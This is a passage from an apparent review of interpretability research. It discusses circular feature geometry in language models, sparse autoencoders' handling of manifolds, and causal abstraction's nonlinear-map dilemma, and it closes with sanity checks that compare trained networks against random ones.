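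Here $I(a;b)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one part from the other. For a two-dimensional feature, $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a straight line. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. The scores are a matter of degree, and a circle with only seven values is not an ideal case. If the days sat exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon, a line through two corners would contain two sevenths of the points, so $M_\epsilon$ would be at least $2/7$.

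The researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions so that they could find candidates without choosing concepts in advance. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th on a combination of the two scores, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. They found little else that was interpretable. In Mistral 7B, they looked through about 2,000 groups and found only the days and months to be clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

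### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They used 49 prompts about days, one for each combination of a day of the week and a duration of one to seven days, and 144 similar prompts about months.

| Model | Days correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
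| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than chance, so a model can form the representation without being able to use it for this task.

For the other two models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle. They moved that point to where a different day should be and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. This edit would have destroyed any information about the day that the model used from outside the circle's plane. In the early layers, the edit shifted the answer toward the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. It also worked when they took the plane from the SAE latents instead of fitting it to the task.

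They also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, where no day lies, and concluded that Mistral 7B uses the angle to determine the day. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" land on the Sunday and Tuesday sides of Monday, respectively. This continuity is hard to explain if the circle is just seven separate directions in the same plane.

### Wednesday plus four days

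A circle seems ideal for calendar arithmetic because adding days becomes a rotation. Put Sunday at angle 0 and space the days $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees apart. Wednesday is then at 154.3 degrees, or $(-0.901,\ 0.434)$, and adding four days means turning by 205.7 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.901 & 0.434 \\ -0.434 & -0.901 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.901 \\ 0.434 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

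Four days after Wednesday is Sunday. If the days lay on a single line, with Sunday at 0 and Wednesday at 3, adding 4 would give 7, and the model would need another, nonlinear step to turn 7 into 0.

Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might compute with circles, as small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition. When asked for the month six months after August, it computes $6 + 8 = 14$ and converts 14 to February.

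The paper's main evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. When the small layer-18 subspace that holds the result of "6+8=" was patched into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from a question about months into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high) and never produced a month. Month questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them produced different numbers. If the model had rotated around a twelve-month circle, it would have lost the difference between those sums.

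The model's mistakes also fit this account. Most occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". Rotation would make these questions no harder than the rest, whereas a model that adds first has to do an extra conversion. When the model got a question about months wrong, patching showed that it had often still computed the correct sum.

Feucht and colleagues found that the sum itself is stored on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than along one direction. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 sits at position 4. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of one MLP layer, and found that the same neurons handled months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. To steer the answers by moving points on these circles, they had to increase the radius tenfold, which suggests that later layers also use information outside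 the circles.

Both sets of experiments can be right. The swaps by Engels and colleagues show that the model uses the day encoded in the weekday circle, but not how it computes the answer from that day. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circle for the answer becomes reliably detectable only at layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Mistral 7B might still compute the answer by rotating the circle, since Feucht and colleagues did not test that model.

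### Are circles linear?

The weekday circle contradicts the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis as the field usually stated it, with one direction for each feature. Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that this wording, which he had helped to write, conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if they combine by addition and if scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its meaning. Olah considers the second claim much more important, because most interpretability work can adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but if features do not behave linearly, it is "back to the drawing board". Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this second sense.

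Most of the existing evidence from probes still holds under the new definition. Every point on the circle defines a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning, such as Tuesday. In the example above, the dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for every other day. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore detect Tuesday perfectly. This means a researcher cannot tell from a perfect probe whether Tuesday is a feature of its own or a point on a larger feature.

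The definition still excludes representations in which scaling a vector changes its meaning. In the onion code of the small recurrent networks, for example, scaling a symbol's vector by 0.4 moves the symbol to the next position in the sequence. A single neuron that numbers cities from 1 to 100 is also excluded, because scaling its activation changes which city it represents. The circles have fit the definition so far. In GPT-2, the weekday group varies most along a direction of intensity, so its overall shape is closer to a cone than a flat ring.

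If a feature can span several directions, a list of directions is not a list of features. A circle has infinitely many rays, none more natural than its neighbours, so we can't count a layer's features until we decide which rays belong together. Olah proposed continuity as one sign that they do, but was not at all confident that any of these definitions would last. Allowing extra dimensions also makes linearity harder to refute, because its defenders can give a feature that doesn't fit on a line a second dimension, then a third. The claim remains meaningful only if the number of dimensions is small compared with the number of values the feature can take.

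### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks line length

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a model computing with a curve. It examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, which is common in language models' training data. To predict the next break, a model has to count the characters on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. The study used prose that the researchers had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

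A linear probe predicts the character count from the activations after layer 1 almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the model doesn't store the count along a line. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to account for 95% of their variance. A curve or surface along which a concept's values are arranged is called a manifold. Ten latents cover this one, each active over its own range of counts, with two active at most points.

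Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough. The first is that the counts would be hard to tell apart. If 150 counts are evenly spaced along a ray, the last vector is 150 times as long as the first. Transformers rescale their activations before using them, which removes most of the differences in length.

The other reason has to do with attention. A head decides how strongly one token attends to another using a dot product between two transformed activations. Suppose the current token stores a count $i$ and the last line break stores a line width $w$. With one dimension each, the dot product is a constant times $i \times w$, which keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near the end. Now put both on a circle, at angles $\omega i$ and $\omega w$, and let the head rotate the count forward by $\omega\varepsilon$. For vectors of length 1, the dot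 product becomes

$$\cos\big(\omega(i + \varepsilon - w)\big)$$

which peaks when $w - i = \varepsilon$, that is, when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With $\varepsilon = 5$, the head attends most strongly to the line break at character 45 of a 50-character line and at character 95 of a 100-character line.

The heads that Gurnee and colleagues found do the same thing to the real curve, which the circle simplifies. The heads' weights twist the character-count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. One head can't give a precise estimate of the characters left, since its output is similar with 5 left and with 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a clear one. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits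 from those where it does not.

The researchers tested this account in three ways:

- They removed the subspace for the count from an early layer. Predictions got much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise.
- In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
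- They inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to code. Heads that normally look back to the previous line break were drawn to the "@@" instead, and the model stopped predicting a break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones mostly looked like code.

The third test is the most persuasive because it predicts a mistake on ordinary input, with no editing of activations.

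This case also bears on sparsity, because every token in a wrapped text has a character count and the feature is therefore always active. Gurnee and colleagues describe its subspace as densely active. Each latent is sparse only because it covers part of the range of counts. The computation is also spread across the heads in the first layer. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added.

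### What a sparse autoencoder does with a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turned these examples into a general model. They suppose that an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold that is active on the input:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active manifolds, $m_i$ is a point on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ maps that point into activation space. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the usual picture of sparse linear features. They treat the formula as a working model and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

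An SAE captures a manifold, in their terms, if one small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. A circle needs two latents, one for each axis of its plane. Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose a manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace, $k$ of the latents span that subspace, and the SAE's reconstruction error is small. Capture then follows if the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between any two latent directions, satisfies

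$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

For a circle, the limit is 1/3, so any two latents must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. For a curve in six dimensions, such as the one for character count, the limit is 1/11 and the minimum angle is 84.8 degrees.

At most two directions in a plane can satisfy this condition's limit of 1/3, so the theorem assumes that the dictionary has no spare latents on the circle, but trained dictionaries do have them. When Engels and colleagues linked latents in Mistral 7B whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, they got about 2,700 groups, so that dictionary is well over the limit. The theorem also assumes an idealised procedure for choosing which latents to activate, and an SAE's trained encoder may choose differently.

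An SAE's training objective favors using more than two latents to represent a circle. With only two, both must be active for nearly every point, which makes the sparsity penalty high. The penalty is lower when each latent covers a short arc. Engels and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment, where an SAE with two latents used both on every input, while one with ten spread them around the circle and activated only some at a time.

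Bhalla and colleagues call this second solution tiling. It has two forms, shattering and dilution, which one can picture with the weekday circle (the numbers of latents are only illustrations):

| Regime | Latents for the circle | Active on one day | Relation between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | Both | Active together |
| Tiling by shattering | 7 | 1 | Exclude each other |
| Tiling by dilution | 20 | Several, overlapping with those for nearby days | Some active together, some exclusive |

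All three can reconstruct the activations equally well. Dilution is the hardest to interpret because no latent corresponds to a day or an axis.

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data in a 128-dimensional space from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, with four manifolds active at a time. They trained SAEs with 512 latents and varied how many latents could be active at once. Capture was best at around four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with more, the SAEs shifted toward dilution. Even at its best, capture must have been incomplete, because the shapes need between one and four dimensions each, or about 2.6 on average, so capturing four of them in full would take about ten active latents.

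They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages, dates and days of the week. None captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents, well past the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which places these SAEs in the dilution regime. For years, many latents responded to the last digit, so they became active once a decade, while others tracked the decade itself.

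Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains several complaints about SAEs, including that their dictionaries change from run to run, since many different tilings fit the same curve equally well. The character count is an exception, because Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided it into nearly the same ranges. This is perhaps because the start of a line provides a fixed end point, which a circle lacks.

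### Single directions and groups of directions

Concepts that need more than one direction cause the most trouble when latents are interpreted one at a time. A latent can be correctly described as active on Tuesdays, but that description doesn't show that the days of the week form a circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this a complexity tax, because ten latents and all their interactions describe what one curve and a twist describe more simply. Descriptions written by language models may not help, since *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports cases where they don't fit the latents that track position in a line. When a concept is diluted across many latents, removing one is also a weak test, because its neighbours cover the same values.

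A single steering vector can still push a model toward a fixed value, such as Thursday, but it cannot represent a change, such as "one day later". On the circle above, the vector from Wednesday to Thursday is $(0,\ -0.868)$. Added to Sunday, at $(1,\ 0)$, it gives $(1,\ -0.868)$, whose angle is closest to Saturday's, so the model would move a day backward. Large steps along a straight line also pass near the centre of the circle, where the activation represents no day clearly. Halfway from Wednesday to Saturday, it is only 0.22 from the centre.

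The fix is to steer along the curve instead of in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) defines this as moving in the manifold's own coordinates, so that the path from Wednesday to Saturday runs through Thursday and Friday. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared the two methods by steering a model's estimate of the mean of a series of numbers. Straight-line steering distorted the predicted distribution, while steering along the curve kept it much closer to the target.

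Patching needs even less change, since researchers can swap a subspace as easily as a direction. They did so in the experiments on weekdays, addition and line length, but in each case they could label every input with a day, a sum or a count before fitting the subspace. An SAE needs no labels, but to keep that advantage researchers must find the groups from the latents themselves.

Engels and colleagues grouped latents by direction, which works when neighbouring tiles overlap. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this fails in general, because latents that capture the same manifold can be perpendicular, as can tiles from distant parts of a curve. They instead fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together or exclude each other, after controlling for all the other latents. The model recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one that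 tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text. But their comparison of grouping methods on Llama 3.1 8B used only three manifolds and the top three latents for each. They call such grouping a workaround until there is a method for finding manifolds directly, because the SAE objective does not reward keeping a manifold's latents together.

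## Untrained networks that pass interpretability tests

Before training, a neural network has random weights and has learned nothing. It still turns different inputs into different activations, and a method that looks for structure will often find some. If a method gives much the same result on a random network as on a trained one, the result is not evidence that training created the structure. Li and colleagues made this comparison for Othello-GPT, and even their nonlinear probes could barely read the board from a network with random weights. Causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have been much worse at distinguishing trained networks from random ones.

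### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis about how a network solves a task, written as a short algorithm with named intermediate variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task whose input is four short vectors, $x_1$ to $x_4$. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does:

$$y = \big[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big]$$

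One algorithm for this task checks whether the left pair matches ($L$) and whether the right pair matches ($R$), then compares $L$ with $R$. A network could get the same answers in another way, so researchers test for these intermediate variables with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, set whatever is supposed to hold $L$ to its value from a second input, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. Suppose $L$ is true and $R$ is false for the first input, so the answer is "false". If $L$ is false for the second input, then after the swap both variables are false and the network should answer "true". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the algorithm's answer. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

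To make a swap, a researcher has to know where the network stores $L$. An alignment map $\phi$ rewrites an activation $h$ as another vector of the same length, in which some entries belong to $L$, some to $R$, and the rest to neither. The researcher swaps the entries for $L$ and then applies the inverse map to get back to an activation:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{second}})_L,\ \phi(h_{\text{first}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

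If $\phi$ leaves activations unchanged, the assumption is that each variable has its own neurons; if $\phi$ is a rotation, it is that each variable has its own subspace, as in the multidimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers usually find $\phi$ by training it to make the swaps succeed as often as possible, as Csordás and colleagues did with the rotation for their recurrent networks.

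### Any network, any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, with perfect interchange accuracy. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
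- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable a place in the right order, with an entry to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second one with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

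The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single variable $L$ and a map with two entries, one for $L$ and one spare. Give every input $x$ its own code number $c(x)$ and write it in both entries:

$$\phi(h(x)) = \big(c(x),\ c(x)\big)$$

Swapping in $L$ from a second input $x'$ gives the pair $(c(x'),\ c(x))$. No input produces this pair without a swap, because its two entries differ, so we can choose freely which activation $\phi^{-1}$ assigns to it. The pair identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output with $L$ from $x'$ and everything else from $x$. We make $\phi^{-1}$ send the pair to an unused activation that leads the network to the same output. Such an activation is always available, because uncountably many activations lead to each output and the swaps use only countably many.

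In this construction, $\phi$ performs all of the algorithm's computation. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. The entry for $L$ identifies the whole input, so it could just as well represent any other variable. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that training can find one or that it would work on new inputs.

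### Random networks that match an algorithm

Their experiments show that training can find maps that are nearly as uninformative. The researchers first trained a small network, with three layers of 16 neurons, on the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for $L$ and $R$ fell substantially at the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find early in the network. With nonlinear maps, the drop disappeared. Where the network appeared to hold a variable therefore depended on which maps the researchers allowed.

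When the same network had random weights, the most complex nonlinear map scored over 80% on inputs the map had not been trained on. As the network was trained, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores.

Another experiment had a known right answer. The same logical function can be computed in two ways:

$$(a \wedge b) \vee (b \wedge c) \;=\; b \wedge (a \vee c)$$

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the intermediate results of the left-hand version in its second layer, and another to store those of the right-hand version. With linear maps, the correct algorithm got a perfect score at that layer in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, the wrong algorithm scored about as well as the correct one.

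The language model experiments used indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "Ana and Ben met at the shop, and Ben gave a pen to" with the right name. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Among Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. Repeat experiments on the largest model with five other random seeds also produced perfect matches in most cases.

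The theorem does not cover untrained networks, since they do not solve the task. They can still pass the test because the accuracy score counts only runs in which the researcher has swapped something, and in those runs the map determines the activation from which the network continues.

As the 410-million-parameter model learned, simpler maps could achieve a high score. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training and even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, and a linear map came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

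In the main experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on new sentences that reused names from the training data. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, they could no longer match the random model to the algorithm, even with a complex map. For the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. So the map for the random model had probably memorised something about particular names. Testing on new names is a useful check on nonlinear maps, but this result comes from one task, and there is no general rule for how different the test inputs have to be.

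### Why linearity cannot simply be dropped

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss anything a network stores nonlinearly, such as the onion code, but if they allow every map, no network can fail the test. They can allow maps of limited complexity, but they have no principled way to set the limit. Researchers who train probes have argued about the same tradeoff for years. Some control for how much a probe can memorise, and others report accuracy alongside complexity or favour probes with a short description, but Sutter and colleagues consider the debate unresolved.

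Linearity therefore has two roles. It is a hypothesis about how networks store information, which the small recurrent networks show is sometimes false. It also restricts the researcher, and without some such restriction, the claim that a network carries out an algorithm is empty. A researcher who gives up linearity because the hypothesis is false still needs another restriction. The onion edit shows that this is possible, because it doesn't need a separate subspace for each position, yet its short formula has little room to compute the answer by itself.

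Some linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too had learned part of it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for indirect object identification because the linear map's accuracy closely followed the model's progress, but they say they cannot justify this formally. The theorem does not undermine the experiments on weekdays, calendar arithmetic and line length, because they all swapped linear subspaces.

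### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE is not trained to match an algorithm, so it has no way of cheating like the maps above. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual scores for SAEs could nevertheless be high on random networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual streams of five versions of each:

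- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, matrix by matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector, so that no word ever looks the same twice.

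For each of 100 latents per SAE, the language model Llama 3.1 70B read passages that activated the latent and wrote a description of what the latent responds to. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to judge whether these were the tokens that activated the latent. Each latent's score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

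In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. The random versions scored lower in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The gap in small models fits an earlier result, which Heap and colleagues cite, that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

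One possible explanation is that text is already sparse before any network processes it, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage. Suppose the input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of many features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

A random linear step changes the directions of the features in its input but not the features themselves or their strengths, so an SAE can still find them even though the network has learned nothing. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments these did not remove the sparse structure, and random networks sometimes made the data look sparser than it was. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

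Defenders of SAEs replied that the scoring pipeline explains much of the result. Many latents in a random network respond to a single token, and a description like "activates on the word *river*" is easy to write and check. Such a latent scores well because its activations are predictable, even if the pattern it detects is trivial.

Heap and colleagues' own data support this. They measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

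$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

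The reply is a good defence of SAEs, but not of the score. SAEs evidently find something different in trained networks, which Heap and colleagues do not deny. They mention a study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained network than from a random one. But a high average score cannot show that latents reflect anything the network learned. The same is true of the ratings of latent descriptions that Templeton and colleagues collected for Claude 3 Sonnet.

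### Random dictionaries on a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, each latent's direction $d_i$ is random and stays fixed during training. In another, the same is true of the vector $e_i$, which determines what activates the latent. A third lets the directions move during training, but only up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. The main experiments used layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 74,000 latents.

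| Test | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If these tests measured whether an SAE had found the right directions, the fully trained version should have scored much higher. The baselines are only partly random, though, because the rest of each SAE is trained as usual, and a direction that has moved 37 degrees can have 60% of its length along something it has learned. The activations also come from a trained model and are full of information about real concepts, and tens of thousands of arbitrary directions could probably pick up some of those concepts. The comparison shows that good results on these four tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found sparse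 features in the model, but it gives no reason to doubt that the model has them.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE one latent per feature and the correct level of sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of four popular SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

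The artificial data were linear, sparse and in superposition by construction, so the SAEs were at fault. A poor dictionary is therefore not evidence that the assumptions do not hold for a network. However, the artificial data had many active features for their dimension, with 20 in 100 dimensions (20%), while the Gemma SAEs used at most 320 latents in 2,304 dimensions (14%).

### The dead salmon and the random network

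In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They used a standard analysis that tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It lists published cases in which probes, SAEs, circuit discovery, causal abstraction and methods that highlight important parts of the input gave plausible explanations of random networks.

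The proposed remedy is to treat the random network as a null hypothesis. A researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network and for $B$ random networks with the same architecture. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

For example, if 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

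The paper applies this test to three linear probes, with 100 random networks for each:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia 160M | Final layers |

Probes on every layer of BERT (an early language model from Google) predicted sentiment better than guessing, so a researcher who compared them only with guessing would have reported a discovery at every layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but words like "awful" already convey it, and enough of that information survives layers with random weights for a probe to detect it.

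The probes for places show this more directly because the random networks kept their trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better. The trained layers' contribution is the difference between the trained and random networks, which is much smaller than the difference between the trained network and guessing. These probes were all linear, so using linear probes is not enough to prevent this kind of mistake.

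The right null model depends on the question. Randomising all the weights tests whether training created the structure, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers added to it. A partly trained model can show whether the structure appeared together with the ability it is meant to explain, as Sutter and colleagues saw with their linear maps.

The choice of score matters just as much. On Heap and colleagues' largest model, the automated interpretability score would probably fail to separate trained from random networks, while the entropy of the latents would succeed. Testing SAEs this way also takes a lot of computing, because each random network needs a new dictionary. At the 12 hours that Korznikov and colleagues report for one SAE, 20 random networks would take 240 hours on a single high-end chip.

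*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes beating a random network as a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can all clear it. Its example is a tiny model whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher removes $B$, the model still works, so $A$ looks like the complete circuit. Removing $A$ instead makes $B$ look like the complete circuit. Comparing the model with random ones would not help to choose between these explanations, but setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the second. The output changes to 1, which would not happen if $B$ were the whole circuit. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit that contains only $A$.

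## Sparse dictionaries that change from run to run

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against, but they can retrain the SAE with a different random seed and compare the results. If a layer stores a definite set of sparse features, each along its own direction, well-trained SAEs should learn the same directions whatever their starting weights. They share only some directions, and it is not obvious whether this is because the SAEs are flawed or the assumption is wrong.

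### How many features a layer can hold

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that the linear representation hypothesis usually combines. The first is that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The second is that a linear probe can recover each strength from that sum. An activation can be such a sum even when interference prevents linear probes from recovering the strengths.

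Suppose a layer has $d$ dimensions and $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active at once, with strengths $x_i$ between −1 and 1. If a probe reads feature $i$ along the feature's own direction $W_i$, which has length 1, it gets

$$W_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} x_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)$$

The sum is the interference. At most $k$ of its terms are nonzero, so it stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Garg and colleagues' proof implies that suitable directions exist, and that one can find them by drawing at random, once

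$$d > \frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of dimensions needed depends much more on the number of active features than on the total number of features. Squaring $m$ only doubles $d$, but doubling $k$ halves the overlap that the probes can tolerate, which takes four times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of directions and linear probes can do much better. A nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions if it searches for the strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation.

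The $k^2$ covers the worst case, a combination of active features in which all the interference pushes the same way. Usually much of it cancels. Vompa (2026) proved in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that, without noise, random directions work for any single combination with probability at least $1-\delta$ when $d \ge (2k/\varepsilon^2)\ln(2m/\delta)$. The table applies these formulas to a million features, with $\varepsilon = ½$ (enough to tell "on" from "off") and $\delta = 0.01$.

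| Active features | Linear probes, every combination | Linear probes, a given combination, 99% probability | Nonlinear decoder, every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,100 dimensions | 1,530 dimensions | 115 × a constant |
| 20 | 88,400 dimensions | 3,060 dimensions | 216 × a constant |

By these formulas, Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions are enough for 4 active features out of a million if the probes must never fail, and for 26 if they may fail 1% of the time. SAEs commonly use 64 or more active latents. The formulas give a sufficient number of dimensions, so a layer could hold more features than they guarantee, but the margin is smaller than the phrase "exponentially many features" suggests.

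An SAE's encoder is a set of linear probes, each followed by a threshold and a ReLU. Garg and colleagues proved that adding the threshold and ReLU does not substantially raise the capacity. Vompa points out that transformers can run iterative, nonlinear decoders, so they could pack features more densely than an SAE can read. A network might then have a definite set of features that no ordinary SAE could recover, though Vompa's argument gives no evidence that transformers actually pack features this way.

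Capacity bounds also don't show that language models use superposition. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy networks, so they could count them. In a trained language model, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the features are usually unknown, and researchers estimate them with tools such as SAEs. The size of a dictionary isn't a count of features either, because the researcher chooses it. Researchers therefore still infer superposition in large language models from polysemantic neurons, the partial success of sparse dictionaries and the large number of things a model has to represent. Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) introduces SAEs with the words "If superposition is real".

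### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. The SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This standard is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, but only 42% of the latents met it. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% met it.

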